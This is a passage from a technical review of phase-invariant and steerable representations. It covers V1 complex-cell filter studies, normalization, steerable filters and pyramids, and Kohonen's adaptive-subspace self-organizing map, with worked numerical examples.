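In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) again studied cats, using patches of natural images and correcting for the correlations between neighbouring pixels. They found two significant filters in 17 of 26 complex cells and only one in the other nine. The paired filters closely resembled Gabor filters about 90 degrees apart in phase. The cells responded more strongly as the match to a filter grew, whether the match was positive or negative, which confirms the prediction about contrast sign. An eigenvalue had to lie at least 12 standard deviations from the mean of the controls to count as significant, so weaker filters could easily have been missed.

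Studies of macaques found more filters per cell. In 2004, Rust and colleagues reported at least two excitatory dimensions in direction-selective simple cells and as many as seven in direction-selective complex cells. Their larger 2005 study included 18 simple and 41 complex cells, with an average of 55,000 spikes per cell. Every simple cell had between one and three excitatory filters beyond the spike-triggered average, and many complex cells had more than two. Of the 59 cells, 41 had suppressive filters, which in direction-selective cells were mostly tuned to the direction opposite the preferred one.

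Rust and colleagues think the difference from the cat results comes mainly from the number of spikes, though they do not rule out a difference between species. They also checked whether the extra filters could be artefacts. Simulated eye movements produced too few spurious filters to explain the results. Bursts of spikes would create time-delayed copies of the strongest excitatory filters, but the recordings showed no such copies.

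A more direct check was to play the filters back to the cell as films. For one complex cell, the energy model predicted only a weak response to a film of the sixth excitatory filter, but the cell responded strongly, as the full model predicted. At least in this cell, the extra dimensions affected firing.

### Shifted copies of the same filter

The extra filters could arise in a complex cell that sums two-filter energies over several positions. Rust and colleagues simulated such a cell by adding the energies of five quadrature pairs at neighbouring positions, with the largest weight in the middle. Spike-triggered covariance analysis of the simulated responses gave filters much like those found in real cells. The strongest pair occupied the centre of the field, and the later filters were weak in the centre and strong at the edges.

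An example with two overlapping filters shows how this pattern arises. Let a and b have length 1 and the same shape, with b shifted slightly so that a · b = 0.8. The sum (a · x)² + (b · x)² has its largest weight, 1.8, along a + b, where the filters reinforce each other. Its other weight is 0.2, along a − b, where they largely cancel except at the edges. The analysis therefore finds one strong filter and one nine times weaker, even though the two underlying mechanisms are equally strong. A short recording would probably reveal only the strong filter.

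The data also supported the rule for combining the filters. When Rust and colleagues plotted the firing rate against the responses of two excitatory filters found by the covariance analysis, the lines of equal rate were ellipses, as a weighted sum of squares predicts. In one complex cell with six such filters, the weights were 1, 0.98, 0.74, 0.48, 0.68 and 0.45. The two strongest filters had almost equal weight, so phase within their plane made little difference. But with unequal weights, the sum is the squared length of a projection only after each axis is rescaled by the square root of its weight.

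Vintch, Movshon and Simoncelli (2015), in *A Convolutional Subunit Model for Neuronal Responses in Macaque V1*, built shifted copies of a filter into their model. The model has an excitatory and a suppressive channel, each of which applies one small filter at many positions, passes every response through the same curve, and takes a weighted sum. The fitting procedure chooses the filter, the curve and the weights. They compared this model with three others on macaque cells, including the 52 cells that Rust and colleagues had recorded with random bars. The scores are average correlations between predicted and measured spike counts on data not used for fitting.

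| Model | Random bars, 52 cells | Flickering pixels, 38 cells |
|---|---|---|
| One linear filter | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Energy model, with an added suppressive pair | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Spike-triggered covariance | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Subunit model | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The correlations are low partly because single spike counts are noisy. For 21 cells, Vintch and colleagues showed the same film of pixels 20 times and used the average response to 19 presentations to predict the response to the twentieth. The subunit model did 76% as well as this benchmark, and the covariance model did 49% as well. The covariance model fitted its training data better than the subunit model did, but it had too many free parameters and so fitted the noise.

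The averages are a somewhat unfair test of the energy model because they include simple cells, which it cannot describe. It scored 0.08 on an example simple cell. On an example complex cell tested with random bars, it scored 0.41, close to the subunit model's 0.42 and a little below the covariance model's 0.47. On a complex cell tested with pixels, it scored 0.28, compared with 0.54 for the subunit model. Two filters can therefore approximate some cells well and others poorly.

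For complex cells, the fitted curve was close to a squaring function and the weights covered a wide area. This result supports squaring and pooling across phases, but it does not show that each position has a matched pair, because Vintch and colleagues did not require quadrature. Squaring and pooling across phases describe complex cells well in both cats and macaques. However, two filters are the wrong number for many macaque cells, and that number looks doubtful even in cats, given the width of the fields that Emerson and colleagues measured.

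### Division by other activity

The energy model also leaves out the influence of stimuli that its filters don't respond to. Normalization, which Heeger proposed in the 1990s, adds this influence by dividing the energy by the activity of a pool of cells, as in his motion model with Simoncelli. Felsen and colleagues note that models of this kind account for several effects of contrast, including why a cell responds less when a second pattern at right angles overlaps the preferred one. If the pool's activity does not depend on phase, the division preserves the energy's phase invariance.

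The suppression that Rust and colleagues found was mostly divisive, and at its strongest it reduced a cell's largest response by 63% on average. But it was tuned to the opposite direction, whereas the standard models use an untuned pool. It appears to sharpen the cell's selectivity as well as control its gain. More recent evidence also supports division. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021) fitted a normalization model to the responses of 166 V1 neurons in two awake monkeys viewing natural images and textures, and the model predicted those responses better than a subunit model did.

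Felsen and colleagues devised a test that the energy model fails, as does a version that divides the energy by |x|². For each patch of a natural image, they made a random-looking partner with the same overall contrast and the same projection onto one of the cell's filters. If the projections onto both filters match, E(x) and |x|² are the same for the two patches, so both models predict equal responses.

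Across 14 complex cells, responses nevertheless grew more steeply with the strength of the filter match in the natural patches. For some cells the partners matched only one of two filters at a time, but the effect also held in the four cells where they matched both. Fourteen simple cells showed no such difference.

The effect came from the phases of the images. Patches with natural phases and random power at each frequency also increased the gain of complex cells, but patches with natural power and random phases did not. The phases of many frequencies line up at natural edges, and the cells' responses depend on this alignment even though they change little when the whole pattern shifts. Felsen and colleagues suggest that natural phase structure causes less suppression, or that the cells have additional excitatory filters that edges also activate. The second explanation would fit the extra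 filters found in macaques.

### One class or two

The energy model assumes that complex cells are a distinct kind of cell. The F1/F0 ratios of V1 cells form two clusters when measured from spikes, but Mechler and Ringach argued in *On the classification of simple and complex cells* (2002) that the firing threshold could produce these clusters even if the cells weren't divided into two kinds.

Suppose a drifting grating raises a cell's membrane voltage by 10 + 5 cos φ millivolts, so that the fluctuation is half the mean. If the cell fires in proportion to the voltage above a threshold of 4 millivolts, its rate follows 6 + 5 cos φ and F1/F0 is 0.83, so it is classified as complex. With the same voltage but a threshold of 10 millivolts, only the positive half of the wave remains and the ratio is 1.57, so the cell is classified as simple.

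Recordings from inside cells support part of this argument. Carandini and Ferster (2000) found in *Membrane Potential and Firing Rate in Cat Primary Visual Cortex* that the threshold increases the distinction between simple and complex cells. This finding does not settle whether the cells' inputs fall into two groups. Fournier, Monier and colleagues, who also recorded membrane voltages in cats and separated simple-like from complex-like components, describe that question as open.

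Model fits to macaque cells also make the distinction between simple and complex cells less sharp. The additional filters that Rust and colleagues found in simple cells were insensitive to contrast sign, like those of complex cells. Vintch and colleagues found that spatial pooling tended to be wider in cells that behaved more like complex cells, with a correlation of 0.42. A single model with a variable pooling width can therefore describe both types, although this does not prove that the population is continuous.

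*Complex Cells Increase Their Phase Sensitivity at Low Contrasts and Following Adaptation* reports that F1/F0 rose at low contrast in cells classed as complex at full contrast, and that in many of them it passed 1, which would class them as simple. In the example above, halving the voltage to 5 + 2.5 cos φ with the threshold still at 4 millivolts raises the ratio from 0.83 to about 1.37. A perfect energy unit would not behave this way, because its output is steady across phase and would stay steady after a threshold. The cells that change category probably pool over phase incompletely, leaving a ripple that the threshold exaggerates when the input is weak.

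## Steerable filters and the coordinates inside a subspace

An energy unit discards the position of a projection within its subspace, but that position often corresponds to something measurable, such as the orientation of an edge. Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, showed how to use this position. They wanted an efficient way to filter images at any orientation. They call a filter *steerable* if every rotated copy of it is a weighted sum of the same few basis filters. The weights depend only on the angle of rotation, so a program can apply the basis filters once and calculate the response at any angle from their outputs.

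### Edge strength and edge orientation

The simplest case uses the slope of a round bell curve, exp(−(x² + y²)). Its derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions are

G₁(0°) = −2x exp(−(x² + y²))

G₁(90°) = −2y exp(−(x² + y²))

Rotating the horizontal one by θ replaces x with x cos θ + y sin θ and leaves the bell curve unchanged, because it is round. Therefore

G₁(θ) = cos θ · G₁(0°) + sin θ · G₁(90°)

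and two basis filters are enough. The responses obey the same rule, because filtering is linear.

Now take a straight edge, and let α be the angle at which the filter matches it best, with the filter's positive half on the bright side. Let A be the response at that angle. A filter turned 90 degrees further responds with 0, since its positive and negative halves cover the same pattern of light. The two basis filters then respond with

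(A cos α, A sin α)

The basis filters are at right angles and equally long, so apart from a common scale factor the projection norm is A, the strength of the edge. The angle of the pair of responses, α, gives the edge's orientation. If the responses are 12 and 5, the strength is 13 and the angle is 22.6 degrees. We can then calculate the response of a filter at 60 degrees without applying it, as 12 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.87 ≈ 10.3.

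Turning the image about the centre of the filters leaves the strength at 13 and turns the pair of responses by the same angle, so the two coordinates together describe a continuous variable. If the image contains a single slanted edge, it would be a mistake to read 12 and 5 as a strong vertical feature plus a weak horizontal one. That reading would be correct for two overlapping edges at right angles, with strengths 12 and 5, which give exactly the same pair of responses. These two filters alone cannot distinguish the two images.

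### Lines, edges and phase

The norm of this pair's responses is invariant to rotation but not to phase. Both filters are antisymmetric, so a thin line through their centre gives a response of 0 at every orientation, however bright the line is. Detecting lines as well as edges requires a steerable quadrature pair.

Freeman (1992), in *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure*, built one from the second derivative of the bell curve,

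G₂(0°) = (4x² − 2) exp(−(x² + y²))

which has a central stripe of one sign and a flank of the other sign on each side. Three copies, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, are enough to steer it. The weight of the copy at angle θⱼ is ⅓[1 + 2 cos 2(θ − θⱼ)], so a filter at 30 degrees is ⅔ of the first copy plus ⅔ of the second minus ⅓ of the third.

The exact quadrature partner of G₂ is not a polynomial times a bell curve, so Freeman approximated it with a third-order polynomial times a bell curve, called H₂. The error of the fit is 1% of the total power. H₂ needs four basis filters, which together with the three for G₂ can produce G₂ at any orientation and phase. At the matching orientation, G₂ responds to a centred line and H₂ to a centred edge. The energy G₂² + H₂² responds to both, and the phase of the pair distinguishes them. A linear filter designed for edges does worse on lines. Freeman notes, for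 example, that the widely used Canny edge filter produces two peaks for a single line, one on each side.

A quadrature pair is enough to calculate the response at any phase, as Perona's *Deformable kernels for early vision* points out. The two filters of an energy unit are therefore basis filters for phase, just as the two slopes of the bell curve are basis filters for rotation.

### Rotation frequencies

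The number of basis filters depends on how the filter varies around a circle. In polar coordinates, with radius r and angle φ, a filter is a sum

f(r, φ) = Σₖ aₖ(r) e^(ikφ)

where k is the number of cycles that a component completes in one trip around the centre. Rotating the filter by θ multiplies component k by e^(−ikθ) and changes nothing else. Every rotated copy is therefore a mixture of the components that the filter already has. Freeman shows that the smallest possible number of basis filters equals the number of non-zero components, counting k and −k separately.

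For G₂, the polynomial 4x² − 2 becomes 2r² − 2 + 2r² cos 2φ in polar coordinates, which contains the angular frequencies k = 0, 2 and −2. The table also includes Freeman's more sharply tuned pair, the fourth derivative G₄ and its approximate quadrature partner H₄.

| Filter | Rotation frequencies | Basis filters |
|---|---|---|
| G₁ | ±1 | 2 |
| G₂ | 0, ±2 | 3 |
| H₂ | ±1, ±3 | 4 |
| G₄ | 0, ±2, ±4 | 5 |
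| H₄ | ±1, ±3, ±5 | 6 |

A filter with infinitely many components is not steerable, but one can drop its highest frequencies. *Principled Design and Implementation of Steerable Detectors* (2018) notes that this approximates any filter as closely as desired if enough components are kept.

For a filter with real weights, the components k and −k combine into two patterns that vary as cos kφ and sin kφ and span a plane. Turning the input by θ turns the projection in that plane by kθ. With k = 2, a half turn of the input brings the projection back to where it started. This suits lines, which look the same after a half turn, and the line's orientation is half the angle in the plane. With k = 3, inputs 120 degrees apart have the same coordinates. Fine angular patterns alias on a pixel grid, which limits how large k can be. *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) caps the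 frequencies of its learned network filters for this reason.

A subspace that contains several rotation frequencies has more than one invariant. The three-dimensional subspace of G₂ splits into a one-dimensional part for k = 0, which responds to round spots, and a two-dimensional part for k = 2, which responds to elongated patterns. Rotation preserves the length of the projection onto each part separately. The norm over all three dimensions combines the two lengths, so a spot and a line can give the same value.

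The merged norm also loses a less obvious invariant. Suppose a subspace contains planes for k = 1 and k = 3, as the subspace of H₂ does. Let φ₁ and φ₃ be the angles of the projection in these planes. Rotating the input by θ changes φ₁ to φ₁ + θ and φ₃ to φ₃ + 3θ, so φ₃ − 3φ₁ stays the same. This difference describes the pattern's shape regardless of its orientation. A unit that outputs only the norm discards both the difference and the orientation.

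### When the norm is exactly invariant

In the four-pixel row, the norm was invariant because shifting carried the plane into itself. No other kind of subspace would have worked. Let V be a subspace with finitely many dimensions, let P be the projection onto it, and let T be an orthogonal transformation, meaning a linear one that preserves lengths and angles. Three statements are then equivalent:

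1. |PTx| = |Px| for every input x.
2. T maps V into itself.
3. PT = TP, so projecting and transforming give the same result in either order.

To get from 1 to 2, take any x in V. Then |PTx| = |Px| = |x| = |Tx|. Since the projection of Tx is as long as Tx, Tx has no component orthogonal to V, so it lies in V.

To get from 2 to 3, write x = p + r, with p in V and r at right angles to V. T keeps the dimension of V, so it maps V onto all of V. It also preserves right angles, so Tr is at right angles to V. Hence PTx = Tp = TPx.

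To get from 3 to 1, note that |PTx| = |TPx| = |Px|, because T preserves length.

For rotations, the second statement is the same as steerability. *Angular Accuracy of Steerable Feature Detectors* (2017) defines a steerable family of functions as one whose weighted sums form a set that rotation does not change. The theorem therefore implies that if the length of the projection is exactly invariant for every input, its coordinates are equivariant. They change by a fixed rule when the input is transformed, because the transformation acts on V as a rotation or reflection.

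The steering formula still holds on a pixel grid, because filters can be added and sampled in either order. But rotating a digital image by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees requires interpolation, which is not exactly orthogonal, so in practice the norm varies slightly.

### Why a Gabor pair is only roughly shift-invariant

A Gabor pair fails the condition for shifts because shifting the filters also moves their bell-shaped window, and no weighted sum of the original filters has its window in the new place.

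The filter itself is a good test input. Scale the cosine filter to length 1, shift it by a distance d, and project it back onto the plane of the original pair. If the window, of width σ, covers at least a cycle or so of the wave, the coordinates are very nearly

e^(−d²/4σ²) · (cos(2πd/λ), sin(2πd/λ))

where λ is the width of one cycle. The angle follows the shift as it should, but the length shrinks. It is 0.94 at d = σ/2, 0.78 at d = σ and 0.37 at d = 2σ. If σ is half a cycle, a quarter-cycle shift costs 6% of the norm, and a shift of a full cycle costs 63%.

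This is consistent with the steady energy of a drifting grating. The theorem requires a constant norm for every input, and a grating is an unusually easy input because it fills the window wherever it drifts. Similarly, rotation is easier than shifting because a round window turned about its centre still covers the same region, while a shifted window of limited width does not.

The planes that are exactly invariant to every shift are each spanned by a sine and a cosine of one frequency, which cover the whole image with no window. The norm of the projection onto such a plane carries no information about location. A local filter mixes many frequencies, and a subspace that contains it and all its shifted copies needs two dimensions per frequency, or 20 for a filter with 10 frequencies. The exceptions are the average brightness and the finest stripes, which need one dimension each. Adding some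 shifted copies to a Gabor pair, as in the complex cell that Rust and colleagues simulated, is a compromise that extends the range of approximate invariance.

### Shiftable transforms and the steerable pyramid

Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992) applied the same reasoning to whole image representations in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*. They were addressing a weakness in orthogonal wavelet transforms, which describe a signal by its coarse and fine components at various positions, using no more numbers than the signal has samples. When they moved a simple signal by one sample, the coefficients changed drastically, both within and between levels of detail.

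The Haar wavelet, the simplest wavelet, measures fine detail in the four-pixel row with two orthonormal filters, (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. The edge (2, 2, −2, −2) gives responses of 0 and 0. Shifted by one pixel, it becomes (2, −2, −2, 2) and gives 2.83 and −2.83, so the energy in the fine band rises from 0 to 16, the entire squared length of the edge. The condition for invariance fails because shifting either filter by one pixel produces a vector outside the plane the two filters span.

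Simoncelli and colleagues call a band *shiftable* if one can calculate the filter's response at any position from the responses the band keeps. They prove that, for evenly spaced positions, a band is shiftable exactly when shifting the input never changes the sum of the band's squared responses. A shiftable band needs at least as many responses as the filter has frequency components. On a row of four pixels, the Haar filter has three frequency components but the wavelet transform keeps only two responses, so the band is not shiftable. Keeping the responses at all four positions makes the sum constant under shifts, but the representation then contains more numbers than the image.

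The constant sum covers a whole band, so it is invariant but carries no information about location. Locating something still requires the individual responses or a local energy, which changes with position.

The same idea extends to orientation and, with more difficulty, to scale. A transform can be shiftable in position and orientation together, but it cannot be exactly shiftable in position and scale if it keeps only some samples of each. Shiftability in position requires a filter with a limited range of frequencies, shiftability in scale requires one with a limited extent in space, and no filter has both properties exactly. Simoncelli and colleagues avoided this conflict in one dimension by keeping every position and sampling only the scales, with six filters.

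For images, they built the *steerable pyramid*, which is shiftable in position and orientation. It divides an image into bands of detail about an octave apart, and divides each band among four filters at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. In the frequency domain the filters vary with angle as cos³ θ. Since

cos³ θ = ¾ cos θ + ¼ cos 3θ

the rotation frequencies are ±1 and ±3, and four filters are exactly enough to steer. Each coarser level has a quarter as many pixels, so the levels together hold 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 as many positions as the image. With four orientations, that makes 16/3 times as many coefficients as pixels. Simoncelli and Freeman (1995), in *The Steerable Pyramid*, generalized the design to any number of orientations; n of them cost 4n/3 coefficients per pixel.

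Noise removal, one application of the pyramid, uses the length to choose which coefficients to weaken and the coordinates to rebuild the image. Simoncelli and colleagues measured the local energy with quadrature pairs, steered the filters to the dominant orientation, and weakened the coefficients wherever the energy was low. They then rebuilt the image from the coefficients, which still carried the phase. The energy alone could not have rebuilt it, because it discards the phase. On one noisy photograph, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 12.4 to 23.0 decibels, compared with 19.2 for a Wiener filter, a standard linear method. They had roughly tuned the thresholds to minimize the error, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

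### Reading the angle

For the two slopes of the bell curve, the angle comes directly from the two responses. Filters with more rotation frequencies need an extra step. Freeman measures the energy of a steered quadrature pair as a function of its orientation θ and writes it as a series,

E(θ) = C₁ + C₂ cos 2θ + C₃ sin 2θ + …

The pair (C₂, C₃) has rotation frequency 2. Half its angle estimates the dominant orientation, and its length S = √(C₂² + C₃²) measures how strongly that orientation dominates. With C₂ = 3 and C₃ = 4, S is 5 and the estimated orientation is 26.6 degrees. The estimate is exact if the neighbourhood contains a single orientation.

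C₂ and C₃ do not identify a dominant orientation at the centre of a symmetrical cross. Turning the cross by 90 degrees leaves it unchanged, so E(θ) repeats every 90 degrees and both coefficients must be zero, though the average energy C₁ can still be large. Freeman's orientation map therefore showed no dominant orientation where lines crossed, although the full curve E(θ) from the sharper G₄ and H₄ filters showed both lines. A small S can result from a faint image or from strong orientations that cancel.

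Near a crossing, the two lines also interfere in the energy of the broader G₂ and H₂ filters, as two overlapping gratings do. Freeman found that averaging the energy over neighbouring positions removes most of the interference but also blurs the location.

Noise makes the angle less reliable as the norm shrinks. Suppose each of the two coordinates has an independent random error with standard deviation s. Error along the projection changes its length, and error at right angles to it changes its direction, so when the norm A is much larger than s, the typical angle error is about s/A radians. For the edge with responses 12 and 5, s = 1 gives an error of about 1/13 radian, or 4.4 degrees. At a tenth of the contrast, the norm is 1.3, and about one reading in ten is wrong by more than 90 degrees. With no edge, every angle is equally likely, although the noise alone produces an average norm of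 1.25.

In a plane with rotation frequency k, the error in the input's orientation is k times smaller, s/(kA), but the orientation is determined only up to the k-fold ambiguity.

Even without noise, the angle is unstable near zero. If the coordinates move from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0), the input may have changed by only 0.2, but the angle jumps by 180 degrees. The coordinates never move further than the input does, so it is safer to combine them and calculate an angle only at the end. Faint readings then have little effect, much as in Freeman's orientation maps, where the length of each line is proportional to S. Combining coordinates also avoids errors where the angle wraps around. Two lines at 2 and 178 degrees are nearly parallel, but their average angle is 90 degrees. In a plane with k = 2, their coordinates lie at 4 and 356 degrees, and if the lines are equally strong, the sum of those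 coordinates points to 0 degrees.

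## Kohonen's adaptive-subspace self-organizing map

Teuvo Kohonen had a network learn subspaces from examples, whereas Freeman and Adelson had calculated theirs from a filter and a transformation they already knew. In *Emergence of invariant-feature detectors in the adaptive-subspace self-organizing map*, Kohonen (1996) trained the network on moving patterns without assuming any formula for the filters. The network represents an invariant feature as a subspace, and the feature's value is the length of the input's projection onto that subspace. Hyvärinen and Hoyer later adopted this principle from him.

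Kohonen's older self-organizing map is a grid of units, each of which stores one vector, a typical input. When a new input arrives, the unit with the nearest stored vector wins, and the winner and its neighbours on the grid move their vectors towards the input. After many inputs, neighbouring units store similar vectors. The adaptive-subspace version, or ASSOM, replaces each unit's stored vector with an orthonormal basis of a small subspace, and a unit of this kind is called a *module*.

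### One round of training

The training data come in *episodes*. An episode is a short set of inputs that differ only by the transformation of interest, such as patches cut from one picture at slightly different positions. Nong (2012), in *A principal components analysis self-organizing neural network model and computational experiment*, lists the steps of a round:

1. Collect an episode.
2. For each module, project every input of the episode onto the module's subspace and add up the energies.
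3. Declare the module with the largest sum the winner of the whole episode.
4. Take the inputs one by one, and rotate the bases of the winner and its neighbours on the map towards each.
5. Shrink the weights of the basis vectors slightly, setting the smallest to zero.
6. Make each basis orthonormal again.

The next round uses a slightly smaller learning rate and a narrower neighbourhood.

The third step introduces invariance. For example, two modules could compete for the edge in the four-pixel row. One has the filters w₁ and w₂, and its energy is 16 wherever the edge sits. The other has w₁ and a filter for fine stripes, (½, −½, ½, −½), and its energies over the four positions are 16, 0, 16 and 0. The modules tie when the edge is in its first position, but over the episode of all four positions the first module wins with a total energy of 64 to 32.

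The rotation in the fourth step replaces each basis vector b by

[I + λh · xxᵀ / (|x̂| |x|)] b

where x is the input, x̂ its projection onto the module's subspace, λ the learning rate, and h a factor that decreases with distance from the winner on the map. Since xxᵀb equals (b · x)x, the rule adds to each basis vector a multiple of the input, in proportion to that vector's own response. A negative response adds a negative multiple, which does no harm because a subspace that contains x also contains −x. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Subspace Sampling for Class Imbalance Processing*, divide by |x̂|/|x| instead of the product. The two versions agree for inputs of length 1, but only the product makes the update independent of contrast.

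### An update in three dimensions

Let a module's plane in three-dimensional space have the basis vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let the input be (3, 4, 12), which has length 13. The responses are 3 and 4, so the projection norm is 5 and the remainder has length 12. With λh = 0.65, a large step that makes the movement easy to see, the factor in front of xxᵀ is 0.65/(5 × 13) = 0.01. The basis vectors become

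(1, 0, 0) + 0.01 × 3 × (3, 4, 12) = (1.09, 0.12, 0.36)

(0, 1, 0) + 0.01 × 4 × (3, 4, 12) = (0.12, 1.16, 0.48)

These vectors are not of length 1 or at right angles to each other. To fix this, we scale the first to length 1, subtract from the second its component along the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives (0.94, 0.10, 0.31) and (−0.20, 0.93, 0.30). The responses to the same input are now 6.99 and 6.72, the projection norm has grown from 5 to 9.7, and the remainder has shrunk from 12 to 8.7.

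The plane has rotated about the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is at right angles to the input and lies in both the old plane and the new one. The angle between the input and the plane has fallen from 67 to 42 degrees. Another input from the episode will usually rotate the plane about a different direction, and over many rounds the plane settles where it captures as much as possible of the episodes it wins.

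If θ is the angle between the input and the subspace, a small step turns the subspace by about λh sin θ. An ordinary gradient step on the energy divided by |x|² would turn it by a multiple of sin θ cos θ, which is almost zero when the input is nearly perpendicular to the subspace and the module fits worst. Dividing by the projection norm removes the cosine. Lin and colleagues say Kohonen included the division because he wanted the correction to grow with the error.

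### What the maps learned

When Kohonen trained the map on randomly displaced or moving patterns, the modules developed filters that were invariant to shifts. Rotating the pictures during training produced a different kind of filter, and zooming in and out produced another. *Self-Organized Formation of Various Invariant-Feature Filters in the Adaptive-Subspace SOM* (Kohonen, Kaski and Lappalainen, 1997) reports that when the input contained several transformations, different groups of modules specialized in different ones, and neighboring modules on the map became tuned to similar features.

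The shift-invariant filters looked like Gabor filters, and the two filters in a two-dimensional module were close to a quadrature pair. The training rule includes no waves or phases, so the pairs must come from the episodes and from the requirement that the basis be orthonormal.

Suppose an episode contains one pattern at every position, with wrap-around. The best plane for this episode is the one with the largest summed energy. Any pattern is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Over the whole episode, a sine filter and a cosine filter of the same frequency collect equal energy, because shifting the pattern by a quarter of a cycle exchanges their roles. The best plane therefore contains both filters of the strongest frequency. For the four-pixel edge, w₁ and w₂ each collect 32 over the episode, and any direction perpendicular to both collects none.

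The quarter-cycle difference follows from orthonormality, because rotating the basis within the plane shifts both waves equally. Their starting phase is arbitrary and may differ between training runs. Other modules win the episodes in which other frequencies or orientations dominate, so the map comes to cover a range of them.

Real patches don't wrap around, so the equalities are only approximate. The argument also doesn't explain why the waves fade towards the edges of the patch as Gabor filters do. But it carries over to the other transformations. For rotations, it predicts pairs that vary as cos kφ and sin kφ around the centre, which span the planes of the steerable filters. Zooming shifts a pattern along the logarithm of the distance from the centre, so it should favour waves whose stripes widen outwards.

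### Training without marked episodes

The argument depends on each episode containing a single pattern under a single transformation. If the episodes instead mix horizontal and vertical gratings of equal strength, each in all phases, the energy spreads evenly over four dimensions, two for each grating. A plane spanned by one horizontal and one vertical filter then captures as much energy as a quadrature pair does, but its projection norm rises and falls as either grating drifts. The training rule therefore does not favor the invariant plane.

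Chandrapala and Shi (2014) point out in *The generative Adaptive Subspace Self-Organizing Map* that natural film is not marked to show where one episode ends and the next begins. Independent subspace analysis avoids this problem by learning from still images. Chandrapala and Shi kept the film and replaced the marked episodes with a probability model, which Kohonen's version lacks.

Their model treats each input as the product of one module. The module draws random coordinates within its subspace, and noise at right angles to the subspace is added to the result. From one input to the next, the same module probably stays in charge. In the form that Chandrapala and Shi (2016), in *Invariant feature extraction from event based stimuli*, give for a map of R modules, the probability of passing from module c to module d is

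ρ/R + (1 − ρ) if d = c, and ρ/R otherwise, with ρ = 1 − e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δt is the time between the inputs and τ is a constant. With 64 modules and τ = 100 milliseconds, the same module stays in charge with a probability of 0.91 after 10 milliseconds and 0.06 after 300. For each input, the algorithm calculates how probable every module is, given the sequence so far, and updates the most probable one and its neighbours. The boundaries between episodes become something to infer.

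In the 2014 experiments, the model learned detectors like those in the primary visual cortex from an unlabelled sequence of images generated by a realistic simulation of eye movements. It performed about as well as the original algorithm, so its benefit is the data it can use.

The 2016 experiments used an event camera, whose pixels report only increases and decreases in brightness. The camera made small random movements in front of a screen that showed a new picture every two seconds. The map had 64 two-dimensional modules. Each patch covered 10 by 10 pixels, with separate values for increases and decreases, giving 200 numbers. The learned pairs of basis vectors resembled Gabor filters, tuned to orientation and frequency. A second map of 256 modules, trained on the outputs of the first, learned patterns that suggested corners.

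Chandrapala and Shi then tried to recognize objects by counting how often each module won, ignoring the coordinates inside the subspaces and where and when each win occurred. The first map classified every item correctly in a set of 36 printed characters and a set of 7 faces. Both sets are small, and each character had only two recordings, one for training and one for testing. On 10,000 handwritten digits, the first map reached 83% accuracy, and the two maps together reached 89.9%. An earlier network, trained on ordinary frames and then converted to events, had reached 95.72%.

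### Slow and unstable updates

The rotation rule requires a lot of computation if a program follows it literally. For an input of 200 numbers, the matrix in the square brackets has 40,000 entries, and the program must multiply each basis vector by it for every input in the episode. In *On the Basis Updating Rule of Adaptive-Subspace Self-Organizing Map (ASSOM)*, Zheng, Laurent and Lefebvre (2006) showed that a program can avoid the matrix by computing the response b · x first and then adding a multiple of x to the basis vector. This takes about 400 multiplications per basis vector, and the number grows in proportion to the length of the input instead of its square. They also proposed updating each basis once per episode, with a single weighted sum of the episode's inputs. In their experiments, training was much faster and the maps still developed ordered, invariant filters.

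Zheng, Lefebvre and Laurent (2008), in *Fast-Learning Adaptive-Subspace Self-Organizing Map*, used fast versions of this kind to classify photographs from ten categories. They described each photograph by the accumulated activity of the modules across the map. Training a separate map for each category worked better than sharing one map among all ten.

Instability is a separate problem. Kohonen's remedy is the shrinking in the fifth step, which sets a weight w to

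sgn(w) · max(0, |w| − ε)

where ε is a small fraction of the change that the weight has just undergone. Weights that are close to zero and still fluctuating therefore vanish, while large or settled weights hardly change. According to Lin and colleagues, Kohonen found that this could remove the instability and gave much better filters, because it pushes the basis vectors towards the dominant frequencies.

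Zhang and colleagues instead built each module as an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a few hidden units and learns to reproduce it at the output. The hidden units have an S-shaped response curve, so large responses level off. They report that training was stable whatever the starting weights, step size and range of the inputs. With this design, however, the output is no longer exactly a projection, and the learned vectors are only roughly at right angles.

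Another limitation is that every subspace passes through the origin, so a module fits poorly when its inputs vary around a typical pattern far from zero. *Adaptive Offset Subspace Self-Organizing Map* (Zheng, Cunningham and Tsymbal, 2006) therefore extends the map to learn subspaces shifted away from the origin.

### Using the winner and using the projection

The simplest applications need only the identity of the winning module. Antonelli, Rucci and Shi (2016) trained the generative version on a humanoid robot that made small head and eye movements. The robot's movement signals and the resulting image motion together lie on a low-dimensional subspace that depends on the target's distance, so the winning module indicates that distance.

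Other applications need the projection itself, not just its length. Lin and colleagues use the map to create artificial examples of a rare class, so that a classifier doesn't learn to ignore it. They project a real example onto each module's subspace and treat the projections as new examples. A neural network trained with these examples had an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.705 over eight data sets, compared with 0.692 with SMOTE, a standard method of creating such examples, and 0.624 with no added examples. The gain over SMOTE is small, and SMOTE found more of the rare cases.

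Zhang and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifier also uses reconstructions. It has one map for each of the ten digits, and in the best-documented version each map has 64 autoencoders with two hidden units. Each map reconstructs an unknown digit as a weighted average of its autoencoders' outputs, and the classifier chooses the digit whose map has the smallest reconstruction error. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 black-and-white numerals of 25 by 20 pixels and tested it on another 10,000. It correctly classified 99.3% of the training set and over 97% of the test set. The classifier can also reject a numeral when the two smallest errors are nearly equal. Rejecting 10% of the test set reduced the share it misclassified to less than 0.5%.

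These results support using subspaces to describe how the members of a class vary, but they do not test learning from episodes. Each training digit had its own winner within the map for its class, and no digit appeared together with shifted or rotated copies of itself. The maps learned about variation in handwriting from the class labels and from the differences between writers.

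## Learning phase-invariant subspaces from still natural images

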